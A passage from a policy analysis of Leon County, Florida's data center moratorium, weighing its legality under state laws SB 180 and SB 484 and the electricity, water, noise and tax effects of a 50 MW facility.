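A developer with no business in Leon County might not qualify to sue, but could probably find a local landowner who qualifies. No large project is known to be pending, so few people have a reason to sue now. That could change as soon as a developer wants to apply, which is when the county would most need the pause to hold up in court.

If a court found the pause void, it would not automatically take effect again on October 1, 2027. Commissioners would have to readopt it, and they probably could not start that process before then because SB 180 also bars proposing such measures.

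The same restriction may delay the county's permanent data center rules. If staff finish their draft in July 2027, commissioners might have to wait until October to consider it. This may be another reason for the longer pause. A one-year pause adopted on October 13, 2026 would have ended 12 days after the restriction lifted, while an 18-month pause ends more than six months after.

### Did Hurricane Isaias add another restriction?

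SB 180 also created a permanent rule for future storms, section 252.422 of the Florida Statutes. The rule may matter to Leon County because Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle days before the commissioners' vote.

| | Section 28 | Section 252.422 |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | Debby, Helene and Milton | Future hurricanes |
| Counties covered | All of them | Those in a federal disaster declaration and at least partly within 100 miles of the hurricane's track |
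| Moratoria barred | On property the storms damaged | On any property |
| End date | October 1, 2027 | One year after landfall |
| Who may sue | Residents and local business owners | Anyone, after giving the county 14 days' notice |

Cross (2026) reported in *Leon County declares state of emergency ahead of Hurricane Isaias* that the county made the declaration before the hurricane, which forecasters expected to make landfall on October 9. Isaias came ashore near Destin as a Category 2 storm, according to 100.7 WFLA's *Trump Approves Emergency Declaration For Florida* (2026).

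Whether Leon meets the two conditions in section 252.422 is unconfirmed. President Trump approved a major disaster declaration on October 27 (WUWF, *President Trump approves disaster declaration for Isaias*, 2026). It covers 15 counties in northwest Florida (Mendoza, *Florida Secures Disaster Declaration for Hurricane Isaías*, 2026). Leon is not among the eight whose residents can get individual aid (Sexton, *Trump OKs individual FEMA assistance for eight Florida counties hit by Isaias*, 2026), but it could be one of the others. Destin is roughly 100 miles from Leon's western edge, so whether Leon meets the distance test depends on Isaias's exact track and where it stopped being a hurricane.

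Even if Leon meets both conditions, the timing is open to dispute. The major disaster declaration came two weeks after the vote, so the county could argue that the restriction did not yet apply. A challenger could answer that the year runs from landfall, regardless of when the federal government names the counties. The challenger could also point to the earlier emergency declaration, if that counts as a "federal disaster declaration" and included Leon.

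If section 252.422 applies, the county's argument about undamaged land fails, because the section covers moratoria on "any property". The first hearing took place before the storm, but that would probably not help the county. Legislators protected some comprehensive plan amendments that were under review at landfall, but not pending moratoria.

Under this section, a county can ask a court whether its action is legal. But Leon would have to stop enforcing the pause until the court ruled, which could create the gap the commissioners wanted to close.

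### Does SB 484 override SB 180?

SB 484 created section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, under which local governments "shall maintain the authority to exercise the powers and responsibilities" of planning and land regulation "granted by law with respect to large load customers". Nearly every Florida local government that wants to restrict data centers before October 2027 depends to some degree on how courts interpret that language.

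When two statutes conflict, courts generally prefer the later one and the more specific one. SB 484 is later and more specific in subject, since it concerns only very large electricity users while SB 180 covers all development. A challenger could reply that SB 180 is more specific in another way, because it deals with a limited period after particular storms.

Most of SB 484 took effect on July 1, 2026, but legislators made section 163.326 effective as soon as the bill became law in May. The county can also argue that this earlier date would make little sense if SB 180 still blocked every new restriction on data centers until October 2027. But legislators may have chosen the date because of another provision in the section, which says that a large load customer does not count as an electric substation under a state law that limits local control over substations. That provision had an immediate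 use whether or not SB 180 still applied.

Leon's best argument comes from the section's statement of purpose. Legislators wrote that the issues raised by large electricity users "shall be addressed through local comprehensive planning and land development regulations". Leon's staff found nothing about these users in the county's plan or code, so the county can hardly address those issues without adopting something new. This argument supports permanent rules more directly than it supports a pause, but pausing to write them is a natural first step.

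The opposing arguments are mostly about wording. To "maintain" authority is to keep what one already has, and the authority "granted by law" in May 2026 was already subject to SB 180. The Florida Senate's bill summary, *CS/CS/SB 484*, also describes the section as maintaining local authority. Section 163.326 does not mention moratoria or SB 180.

Legislators also wrote an explicit override into the part of SB 484 on water permits, where they required a hearing "notwithstanding" an existing statute, a standard way of saying that the new rule overrides the old one. They used no such word in section 163.326. Courts are reluctant to find that a legislature canceled an earlier law without saying so, particularly when they can read the two laws together. Here they could do so by letting counties apply their existing plans to data centers while SB 180 prevents stricter ones.

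A bill to lift SB 180's statewide restrictions directly failed in the same session, which makes an override look less likely. According to Busch, SB 840 would have ended those restrictions in July 2026, limited future ones to hurricane rebuilding and reduced the 100-mile distance to 50. Nick DiCeglie, the senator behind SB 180, sponsored it. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the House never gave it a hearing. However, courts usually give failed bills little weight, and House members could have opposed a general repeal while wanting an exception for data centers.

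On the text alone, the case against an override is somewhat stronger, but a judge who gave more weight to the Legislature's stated purpose could reasonably decide the other way. Leon County needs to win either its argument about SB 484 or its argument about undamaged land. If Isaias has removed the second argument, the county must win the first.

Section 163.326 may also explain why the title of Leon's ordinance covers more than data centers. Legislators preserved authority over large load customers, so a county attorney relying on SB 484 would have good reason to use that term and leave out smaller data centers. Any new limits on a 45 MW data center before October 2027 would have to be legal under SB 180, because SB 484 would not protect them.

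### How other counties and the courts have read the two laws

The Leon County attorney's reasoning on SB 180 is unconfirmed. Other counties have reached conflicting conclusions.

In Pinellas County, on the Gulf coast, Commissioner Kathleen Peters wanted to ban data centers, but WUSF's *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law* (2026) reported in early May that SB 180 made a ban impossible and exposed local governments to lawsuits. After Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 484, county leaders sought legal opinions on whether it overrode parts of SB 180, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. No public copy of those opinions is known.

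Business Observer's *Pinellas County closes the door on large-scale data centers* reported that Pinellas commissioners also asked staff for a resolution stating that the existing code does not allow large AI data centers. Such a resolution avoids the conflict between the two laws because a county that only interprets its current rules has not made them stricter. It would be a sensible choice if the lawyers had doubts about SB 484, but commissioners may have had other reasons.

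Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, took SB 180 more seriously than Leon appears to have done. Commissioner Donna Cameron Cepeda dropped a plan for a five-year moratorium after the county attorney briefed her on the law, according to *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers* (Llovio, 2026). Commissioners instead asked for an ordinance that would take effect only after SB 180's restrictions end or a court strikes them down. That ordinance may still violate SB 180, which bars counties from proposing or adopting stricter rules before October 2027, because a delayed start date doesn't obviously change when the county adopted the rules.

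Madison County, east of Leon, relied on SB 484. Its moratorium ordinance, in the *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026), quotes section 163.326 among its findings. The Santa Rosa Press Gazette's *Commissioner seeks 12-month ban on data centers* overstates the law when it describes SB 484 as allowing local governments to restrict data centers by ordinance. Section 163.326 preserves authority but doesn't specify how much of it survived SB 180. The number of counties with pauses shows that many local officials consider the risk acceptable, but it doesn't make the pauses legal.

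Courts have applied SB 180 broadly in cases about housing. In August 2026, Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled against the city of Palm Coast, which had raised the fees that builders pay toward roads, parks and fire services. She found that the higher fees were a more burdensome land development regulation, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). The city was considering an appeal. Later that month, Circuit Judge Brian Sandor found that SB 180 made an Orange County ordinance illegal, according to Garcia's *Senate Bill 180 strikes again* (2026). The county had passed the ordinance to stop suburban-style housing on 1,300 acres of cattle pasture.

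These rulings hurt Leon in one respect, because if a fee increase that still lets people build is too burdensome, a refusal to accept applications looks even more so. But both cases concerned housing, which is not a large load customer, so neither tested SB 484. Rulings by Florida circuit judges also don't bind other circuit judges, and no appeals court is known to have settled the question.

The closest example involving a moratorium is Deltona, a city north of Orlando, which paused residential development for nine months starting in June 2025. *Local Impacts of SB 180*, by 1000 Friends of Florida, reports that developers gave notice that they might sue. It also reports that the state's Department of Commerce declared several local planning changes void, including a school-capacity policy in Belle Glade unrelated to rebuilding after storms.

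The department may be less eager to defend data centers. According to Busch, its secretary told the mayor of Fort Meade in April 2026 that a data center the city had approved was "fundamentally flawed in its public facility planning". The state is not known to have objected to Leon's pause.

A court could also strike down SB 180 itself. Local governments sued in 2025, arguing among other things that the law covers more than one subject, imposes unfunded costs and intrudes on local self-government, according to Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025). WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025) reported that a Leon County circuit judge refused to block the law that December but let a challenge proceed. In March 2026, Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed four of the five counts in the main complaint, though two claims by an Orange County resident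 survived, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026). No later ruling is known, and Leon would be unwise to count on a ruling before its pause ends.

### Is a pause safer than a ban?

Officials often treat a temporary pause as legally safer than a permanent ban. Joshua Florence, a candidate for the Putnam County commission, argued in *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development* (2026) that SB 484 preserves the power to regulate data centers but does not authorize an outright ban, and that this is why Nassau County chose a moratorium with a fact-finding committee.

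Section 163.326 does not support that distinction, because it mentions neither pauses nor bans and preserves whatever authority a county already had over both. Another part of SB 484 bars the state from issuing a water permit to a large data center that local zoning and planning rules prohibit, which suggests that legislators expected some local prohibitions.

SB 180 gives a pause a small advantage over a permanent ban. A ban written into the zoning code is clearly a more restrictive amendment, while a county can at least argue that legislators meant to bar only moratoria on damaged property. After a new hurricane, a pause loses that advantage in any county that section 252.422 covers.

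The better reasons for preferring a pause come from outside the two statutes. Judges tend to defer to a county that is gathering facts before it decides, and a short delay harms an owner less than a permanent loss. Madison's ordinance shows how a county can present a pause as an open question. Staff are to study the subject and recommend anything from no regulation to prohibition, according to the *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda*. Leon's instruction to staff to draft rules serves the same purpose, but Caban's "not for sale" remark does not help, and a developer's lawyer would probably quote it.

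### What property owners could claim

Owners and developers could also sue under the US Constitution. Developers in several states have argued in federal court that data center moratoria target them and deny them due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one such challenge, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it had, but left the developer free to file again. A developer in Leon would face a similar difficulty if it had no application on file, and would struggle to show that the county had singled it out.

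Even a weak claim can be expensive, and a county may give up before a judge decides anything. A rural county in North Texas repealed its moratorium about two weeks after adopting it because a developer had sued for $100 million, according to FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit* (2026). Texas and Florida give counties very different land-use powers, so the case is weak evidence of who would win in Leon.

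A landowner could also claim that the pause takes private property without compensation. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of claim in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002). Two back-to-back moratoria had stopped nearly all building on the owners' land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The owners argued that this was automatically a taking, just as a rule that permanently removed all of the land's economic value would be.

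The Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that judges must look at the circumstances of each moratorium, including the owner's loss and reasonable expectations and the government's reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but the Court refused to treat all moratoriums that long as takings.

Leon's pause is a little over half as long as the Tahoe moratoria and stops only very large users of electricity. Owners can still farm their land, sell it or build whatever else the zoning allows. A federal takings claim would therefore probably fail unless the owner's circumstances were unusual, such as having already spent large sums on a nearly complete project.

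Owners can also seek compensation under Florida's Bert J. Harris, Jr., Private Property Rights Protection Act of 1995 when a government action "inordinately" burdens an existing use of land or a vested right to use it in a particular way. The burden doesn't have to amount to a taking under the Constitution. An "existing use" can include a future use if it is reasonably foreseeable, suits the land and its neighbors, and has already raised the land's market value.

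Under the Act, temporary impacts generally do not count as an inordinate burden, but one that affects development for longer than a year may count, "depending upon the circumstances". Leon's pause will pass one year in October 2027. A 12-month pause would have stayed within the general exclusion, so the extra six months gave the county more time to write its rules but also created some legal exposure.

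The county's exposure is probably small. An owner would have to show that a large data center was a realistic, nonspeculative use of the land, which would be difficult because nobody is known to have proposed one in the county. The owner would also have to give the county an appraisal of the loss before suing, and the county would then have to make a settlement offer.

A pause usually costs a landowner much less than a ban. Suppose a site is worth $10 million to a data center developer and $4 million to anyone else. A permanent ban could cost the owner the $6 million difference. If the developer is willing to wait, an 18-month pause only delays that $6 million, which costs the owner about $650,000 at an annual rate of 8 percent. If the developer builds elsewhere and no other developer appears, the loss could approach the full $6 million, and the owner's lawyers would argue that the pause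 was in effect permanent.

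## What would a large data center demand of the county's electricity and water?

Even the smallest data center that Florida law classifies as large would probably push Tallahassee's electric utility below its reserve target in summer. Water use is harder to predict because it can vary more than tenfold depending on the cooling system. SB 484's protections for electricity customers don't cover Leon County's two main electric utilities, and its protections for water supplies might not apply to a site that bought its water from a local utility.

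### How much electricity 50 MW is

A 50 MW site would use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power all the time, but most data centers run a little below their maximum. Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, a study of a project in Georgia, assumes an average of 90 percent of full power, which would lower the total to about 394,000 megawatt-hours.

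A typical Florida household uses roughly 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month, so 438,000 megawatt-hours would supply about 33,000 homes. *Data Centers* (2026), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of the companion bill to SB 484, similarly equates 100 MW with the demand of 75,000 homes.

Two electric utilities serve most of Leon County. Tallahassee's city-owned utility sells power inside the city and in some of the unincorporated area around it. Talquin Electric Cooperative, which its customers own, covers parts of Leon and three neighboring counties.

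The city utility sold about 2.82 million megawatt-hours to 125,146 customers in 2025, according to the City of Tallahassee's *Review of the Ten-Year Site Plans* (2026). One 50 MW data center would add about 16 percent to those sales. Talquin Electric Cooperative sold 1.007 million megawatt-hours to 57,261 customers in 2024, according to federal data in BTW Media's *Talquin Electric Coop carries field cost inside the utility bill*, so the same data center would add about 43 percent to its sales.

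A utility could handle either amount, but the city utility is planning for almost no growth in electricity demand. The City of Tallahassee's *2026 Ten Year Site Plan* (2026), filed with state regulators, forecasts that the electricity the utility must supply will rise by 87,000 megawatt-hours between 2026 and 2035. A 50 MW data center would add five times as much.

### Could the city utility supply it?

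A utility needs enough capacity to meet the highest demand of the year, plus a reserve in case a power plant fails. Tallahassee aims for a reserve of 17 percent above its forecast peak. Its plants and solar contracts can provide 737 MW in summer and 795 MW in winter. Summer demand peaked at 599 MW in 2025.

A developer who applied after the pause might open a site around 2030. Adding a steady 50 MW to the utility's forecasts for that year gives these reserves:

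| Conditions in 2030 | Forecast peak | Capacity | Reserve without the site | Reserve with the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer | 599 MW | 737 MW | 23% | 14% |
| Unusually hot summer | 629 MW | 737 MW | 17% | 9% |
| Unusually cold winter | 618 MW | 795 MW | 29% | 19% |

In an ordinary summer, the utility would be about 22 MW short of its reserve target. It plans no new power plants through 2035, but it has a federal grant toward a 15 MW battery. The battery would raise the reserve from 14 percent to about 16 percent if the utility could count on its full output at peak demand.

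Solar would be an expensive way to fill the gap because the utility counts only 20 percent of a solar farm's rated capacity toward the summer peak and none toward the winter peak. To gain 22 MW of summer capacity, the utility would need about 110 MW of new solar, almost twice what it buys now. City officials were considering a study, costing just over $1 million, of several solar and battery projects, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Tallahassee to Advance Solar and Battery Storage Expansion Plans with $1m Study*.

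Buying power from other utilities is also difficult. Tallahassee has connections to Duke Energy Florida and Georgia Power, but its studies show that its ability to import power, which it needs for emergencies, is gradually declining. The largest generating unit, at the Hopkins plant west of the city, provides 300 MW. If that unit failed at the 2030 summer peak, the utility would have to import about 162 MW, or 212 MW with the data center running. It is unconfirmed whether the lines could carry the larger amount.

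The easiest solution would be for a data center to agree to cut its electricity use when the utility runs short of capacity. Tallahassee's utility can already limit use this way at the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, where demand can go from 5 MW to 50 MW from one hour to the next. A data center on the same terms would need no new power plant for the summer peak, though its owner would have to pause some computing or switch to backup generators on the hottest afternoons.

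A data center that ran all night would also give the utility a local buyer for some of its surplus power. On mild nights, demand can fall too low to keep both of the utility's main gas units running, but one unit can't meet the next day's peak alone. The utility therefore sells surplus power to others to keep both units above their minimum output. These net sales totaled 280,000 megawatt-hours in 2025.

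These calculations assume the smallest site that counts as large. A data center big enough to train leading AI models could need several hundred megawatts, and the utility told state regulators that a single modern data center could demand as much as the utility's entire 737 MW. A data center that size would need its own power plant or major new transmission lines.

The utility also wrote that it was "open and welcoming to large loads" and had conducted studies in recent years "as part of data center considerations". It filed these answers in May 2026, about a month before the city manager said data centers could not exist in Tallahassee. No data center was asking to connect at the time, and the utility expected no unusually large customer before 2036. But the studies suggest that someone had at least raised the possibility of one before the county considered a pause.

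It is harder to say what Talquin could supply, because its peak demand is unconfirmed. Its 2024 sales averaged about 115 MW. Talquin is one of nine members of Seminole Electric Cooperative, according to the *Seminole Media Kit 2026* (2026), and depends heavily on wholesale power. In its *Review of the 2026 Ten-Year Site Plans for Florida's Electric Utilities* (2026), Seminole expects demand to keep rising as people move into its members' territories. A system larger than Tallahassee's can absorb 50 MW more easily, but a rural site might still need a new substation and miles of new line.

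Large computing loads can also cause problems for the wider grid. According to Nixon Peabody's *Data Center Siting Strategies* (2026), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent, issued an alert on May 4, 2026, requiring the companies it oversees to act on those risks.

### What would happen to other customers' bills?

A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's cost, such as paying for plants and lines, stays the same however much power it sells. A large new customer can share those costs, which lowers everyone else's portion. But the utility may also have to build new equipment to serve that customer, and it may not recover the money if the customer leaves.

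Suppose the city utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and charges every customer the same amount per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A 50 MW data center would then pay about 13 percent of the total. The dollar amounts here are invented, but the sales and customer numbers are the city's:

| Cost of new equipment | Fixed costs other customers pay | Average change per customer |
|---|---|---|
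| $10 million a year | $95 million | $38 a year less |
| $20 million a year | $104 million | $31 a year more |
| $20 million a year, and the data center closes | $120 million | $160 a year more |

Other customers benefit financially in this example if the new equipment costs less than about $15.5 million a year. The last row is the worst case for them, where the utility has built equipment for a customer that no longer exists.

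*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consulting firm E3, found that states where data centers and other users increased demand had some of the smallest rate increases. States such as California and New York had the largest increases even though demand fell. This is evidence against the idea that data centers always raise bills, but it doesn't show that they lower them, because developers look for cheap power and may choose states where rates would have stayed low anyway.

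The main evidence on the other side comes from PJM, the wholesale electricity market that includes much of the Mid-Atlantic. Utilities there pay power plants to be available in future years, and E3 found that data center demand helped push those payments up, along with plant retirements and the market's design. Florida's utilities don't buy through PJM, so Leon's customers would not face that problem. 1000 Friends of Florida's *Data Centers Special Report* (2026) describes a risk closer to theirs, in which a utility and a developer sign a deal that leaves other customers paying for some of the new plants and lines.

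Cooperatives are often optimistic about data centers. CoBank, a lender to rural cooperatives, wrote that large customers often help lower rates for all members. In SAN's *Why rural electric co-ops hope data centers can help keep rates low*, an executive at Rayburn Electric Cooperative in Texas, which already serves about 300 MW of data centers, said their growth "supports lower rates for all members". Both organizations have a financial interest in new customers, and neither gave figures that could be used to check the claim.

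Caban's statement that data centers are driving up bills in surrounding communities is therefore too general. They have probably contributed to higher bills in some places and may have helped keep bills down in others. In Leon County, the effect on bills would depend mostly on the developer's contract with the utility.

The city would also have an incentive to say yes, because it owns the utility and would receive the revenue. An official in LaGrange, Georgia, told GPB (*Why LaGrange residents are concerned about incoming data center Project Pegasus*, 2025) that a proposed data center would be several times larger than the city's biggest utility customer. He presented that as a benefit, but it is also a risk, because a city can lose much of its utility revenue if such a large customer closes.

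### How SB 484 protects electricity customers

SB 484 requires utilities' rates to "reasonably ensure" that each customer of 50 MW or more pays its own full cost of service. That cost includes the connection, any new transmission and generation, and their operation. Other customers must not bear the risk that a large customer fails to pay.

The Florida Legislature left the method to the Public Service Commission, which regulates utility companies. It may approve several tools, including:

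- **Upfront payments.** The developer pays for equipment such as a substation before the utility builds it, and may get some of the money back over time.
- **Minimum charges.** A developer that reserves 50 MW but uses only 20 MW still pays for some or all of what it reserved.
- **Financial guarantees.** The developer provides security, such as a bank's promise to pay, in case it goes out of business.
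- **Minimum contract periods and exit fees.** A developer that leaves early pays a fee, which can cover what the utility still owes on the equipment.

In the example above, a full-cost rule would charge the whole $20 million to the data center. Guarantees and exit fees would protect other customers if the data center closed, provided the utility set them high enough. A five-year contract gives little protection against the cost of a power plant that takes 30 years to pay off.

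Utilities also may not sign agreements that prevent them from cutting power to a large customer in an emergency. This helps maintain service for other customers, but it doesn't require the large customer to reduce its use at every summer peak. Tallahassee would have to negotiate those reductions separately if it wanted to avoid building more capacity.

### Why those rules leave out most of Leon County

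The rules apply to a "public utility". The House analysis explains that, in this part of Florida law, the term excludes municipal utilities and rural electric cooperatives. It covers only four electric companies: Florida Power & Light, Duke Energy Florida, Tampa Electric and Florida Public Utilities.

The city utility and Talquin are therefore not subject to the full-cost requirement, the emergency power rule, or the ban on serving data centers controlled by certain foreign governments. Unlike the four companies, they also didn't have to file new rates with the state by October 1, 2026. But the land-use part of SB 484 preserves local planning authority over large customers regardless of who supplies their power.

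Legislators had a reason to treat investor-owned utilities differently, since their shareholders may profit from building more plants, while a city utility or cooperative answers to the people it serves. The city commission controls Tallahassee's electric rates, and Talquin's members elect the board that controls theirs. But some of the city utility's customers live in unincorporated Leon County and can't vote in city elections, so they would have little say over a contract that could raise their bills. The county commission would also have little say, because it controls neither utility.

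The Public Service Commission has limited authority over the "rate structure" of municipal utilities and cooperatives, or how they divide costs among kinds of customers. That authority might help if a contract was plainly unfair to households, but it is much weaker than a rule requiring full payment.

Tallahassee and Talquin could adopt similar protections, as utilities like them have elsewhere. A South Carolina cooperative that supplies 19 others set a special rate for customers needing at least 20 MW, according to Who's On The Move's *Central adopts new rate for data centers, other major power users*. Arizona regulators unanimously approved a process for reviewing contracts between several cooperatives and their large customers, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Approves Measure to Ensure Electric Cooperative Customers Don't Pay for Large* (2026). E3 counted at least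 38 new rates for large customers between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in the last two years.

The American Public Power Association, the trade group for municipal utilities, also states in its *Data Center Issue Brief* (2026) that data centers must not impose extra costs on existing customers, though it opposes uniform federal rules. Seven large data center developers have pledged to protect other ratepayers, according to *WY Cooperative Large Load Solutions* (2026), though a pledge is less useful to a utility than a signed guarantee.

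It is unconfirmed whether Tallahassee or Talquin has a special rate for customers of 50 MW. The city utility told regulators only that it would work out an agreement with any large customer that asked to connect. The utility would be better off publishing terms in advance, so that it would not have to draft them while a developer waited.

### How cooling uses water

Evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove a data center's heat. Warm water from the building flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and replaces it.

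Evaporating one liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it used, and would also need to replace any water it drained from the cooling system.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same water through sealed pipes. If it releases the heat through outdoor radiators or air-cooled chillers, it needs very little new water after the first fill. But the fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling does, especially in hot weather.

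Developers sometimes call a cooling system "closed-loop" when only the pipes near the computers are sealed. A second set of pipes then carries the heat to an ordinary cooling tower, which can still evaporate a lot of water. A county reviewing a project therefore needs to know how the heat leaves the site.

Saving water with closed-loop cooling could make the summer power shortage worse. If it added 10 percent to the electricity use of a 50 MW site, the utility would need another 5 MW on hot afternoons, when it has the least to spare. Evaporative cooling, however, is less effective in Leon County because water evaporates less readily in humid air.

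Power plants also use water. A modern gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so generating 50 MW for a day would take about 240,000 gallons. Tallahassee gets nearly all its power from gas. A data center with no cooling towers could still increase water use at the plants that supply it, depending on how those plants are cooled.

### How many gallons a day?

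Data center companies measure water use in liters per kilowatt-hour. Amazon reported an average of 0.15 for its data centers in 2024, and Microsoft reported 0.30 for its 2024 fiscal year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 66 billion liters of water on site and 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or about 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour. An older industry average of 1.8 is still widely used.

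According to a different comparison by the International Energy Agency, which the House analysis repeats, a 100 MW data center consumes about as much water as 2,600 households. A 50 MW site would consume about as much as 1,300. If each household uses 200 to 300 gallons a day, that is about 0.8 to 1.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour.

A 50 MW site uses 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the daily totals are:

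| Rate | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a day at 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon average | 0.15 | 48,000 |
| Microsoft average | 0.30 | 95,000 |
| Threshold in SB 484 | about 0.32 | 100,000 |
| Berkeley Lab estimate | 0.38 | 120,000 |
| International Energy Agency comparison | 0.8 to 1.2 | 260,000 to 390,000 |
| Older industry average | 1.8 | 570,000 |

These totals are slightly high, because companies usually divide water use by the electricity that goes to the computers, while the 50 MW also includes cooling and lighting. But company averages include sites in cooler places that need little or no water for most of the year. A site in Leon County that relied on evaporation would probably be nearer the bottom of the table. Its water use on a hot day would be well above its yearly average.

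Some claims about water use are much higher than any of these figures. The draft *Savannah Data Center Moratorium Ordinance*, from the City of Savannah, Georgia, describes data centers of 10 MW or more as often needing "millions of gallons of water daily". Even at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a site would have to draw about 175 MW to use two million gallons a day. The claim is plausible for a very large campus with evaporative cooling, but not for a 10 MW building.

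### What this would mean for the aquifer and springs

Tallahassee's drinking water comes from the Floridan aquifer, a thick layer of limestone that holds groundwater beneath all of Florida and parts of neighboring states. The city's wells pump roughly 25 million gallons a day. A 50 MW data center would increase that by about 0.2 percent at Amazon's average rate of water use and about 2.3 percent at the highest rate in the table.

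The same aquifer feeds Wakulla Springs, south of Leon County. Wakulla is in Florida's largest class of springs, those that discharge at least 65 million gallons a day. The highest estimate for a 50 MW site is less than 1 percent of that minimum, so one such site is unlikely to have an obvious effect on the springs' flow. A 500 MW campus with the same cooling would use 5.7 million gallons a day, a much more serious demand.

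County-wide percentages can hide local problems. Pumping from a large well lowers the water level around it, which can affect shallower wells nearby even if the aquifer as a whole has plenty of water. Water drained from a cooling system could also carry concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals. In southern Leon County, limestone lies near the surface and water can move quickly through sinkholes and caves toward the springs, so the location of a data center's discharge could matter as much as the amount of water it pumped.

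*Leon County* (2026), published by an anonymous website that tracks data center proposals, gives the county 14 out of 15 points for water capacity, citing abundant supplies and low demand. It gives 18 out of 30 for power. The scores rest partly on rough estimates and can't replace a study of a particular site, but they fit the calculations here, which show that a 50 MW data center would be a bigger problem for the city's electric system than for its water supply.

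### What a developer would need for a water permit

In Florida, anyone who wants to pump a significant amount of groundwater generally needs a permit from a regional water management district. Leon County is in the Northwest Florida district. Under SB 484, the district may not give a large-scale data center a permit if its water use would harm the area's water resources. It must issue the permit if the developer shows that the use:

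- is reasonable and efficient
- won't interfere with anyone's existing legal use of water
- is consistent with the public interest

Florida already applied these three tests to other water users. The tests protect existing users better than future ones. A farmer or town with a permit could object to a data center that would interfere with its supply, but the second test doesn't reserve water for homes not yet built. Permits can last up to 20 years.

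SB 484 changed the procedure for water permits more than the criteria for approving them. The district must now hold a hearing before it approves any permit for a large-scale data center. For other applicants, it can skip the hearing if the request is under 100,000 gallons a day, or if nobody objects and staff have investigated. A data center that later wants to change its permit must go through the full process again.

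Applications for at least 100,000 gallons of water a day must list every source and use of water and include a conservation plan that covers, among other things, recycling cooling water and repairing leaks. A 50 MW site would reach that threshold if it used about 0.32 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a site that matched Microsoft's average would fall just below it. At Amazon's average, a site could grow to about 105 MW before these requirements applied.

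The district must also require a data center to use reclaimed water (treated wastewater) in place of some or all of its groundwater if a suitable supply is available. The requirement applies only if pipes with enough capacity already reach the property boundary and using the water is environmentally, economically and technically feasible. A developer could avoid the requirement by choosing a rural site with no reclaimed water pipes nearby.

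The permit rules cover a data center that applies for its own water allocation. A site that bought water from the city or from Talquin, which also runs water systems, would probably not need its own permit because the utility would be pumping the water. There might then be no state hearing on the data center and no conservation plan from its developer. The utility would still have to stay within its own permit, but residents might have no formal chance to question the data center's water use.

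### How strong is the evidence on noise and generators?

Noise is a common complaint about data centers, but there is much less local evidence on it than on electricity. Residents of Hernando County, north of Tampa, raised it before commissioners advanced a pause, according to WIOD's *Hernando County Considers Pause On New Data Center Projects* (2026). Charlotte County (2026), in southwest Florida, listed it among critics' concerns. Neither account includes noise measurements, so neither shows how loud a data center would be.

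Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that constant noise had become a problem for some people living near them. The main source is usually cooling equipment, which runs day and night. A steady hum can disturb sleep at levels far too low to damage hearing.

Outdoors, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Cooling equipment that measured 65 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 45 at 1,000 feet if nothing else affected the sound. Ten identical units close together would be about 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Someone in a quiet rural area could therefore still hear a large site from outside Leon's 1,000-foot notice area.

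An earlier House version of the data center bill would have banned new data centers within five miles of any home or school unless local officials voted unanimously to allow one. That distance was far greater than noise alone could justify, and it would have ruled out nearly all of Leon County. Legislators left the ban out of SB 484, so the county would have to set its own distance and noise limits.

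Backup generators are a separate source of noise and also produce exhaust. The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* describes an 80 MW building with 33 diesel generators. At the same ratio, a 50 MW site would have about 21.

The generators at Walsh were meant as backup for when the utility's supply failed, although operators also have to test such engines regularly. The Virginia commission found that generators there emitted pollutants but ran very little, and that existing regulations largely limited the harm. Year-round pollution is therefore a weak argument against a data center that uses grid power with diesel backup, but a much stronger one against a data center that runs its own gas plant all day.

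An important difference from Virginia is that a hurricane can knock out Leon County's power for days. A data center's backup generators might then all run at once while neighbors without air conditioning had their windows open. Summer power cuts could add to the generators' running hours. If Tallahassee relied on a data center to cut its demand at peak times, the operator might want to switch to diesel on hot afternoons, when air quality can already be poor. Federal rules limit how long emergency generators can run outside emergencies, so the utility would need to know whether the operator could legally use them before counting on that reduction.

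## What could the county gain or lose in jobs and tax revenue?

A 50 MW data center would probably employ 50 to 100 people permanently. It might pay the county between $4 million and $22 million in property tax in its first year, then less each year until the owner replaced the computers. The county loses little of this by pausing unless the pause turns away a developer who would otherwise have built.

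### The case for a data center

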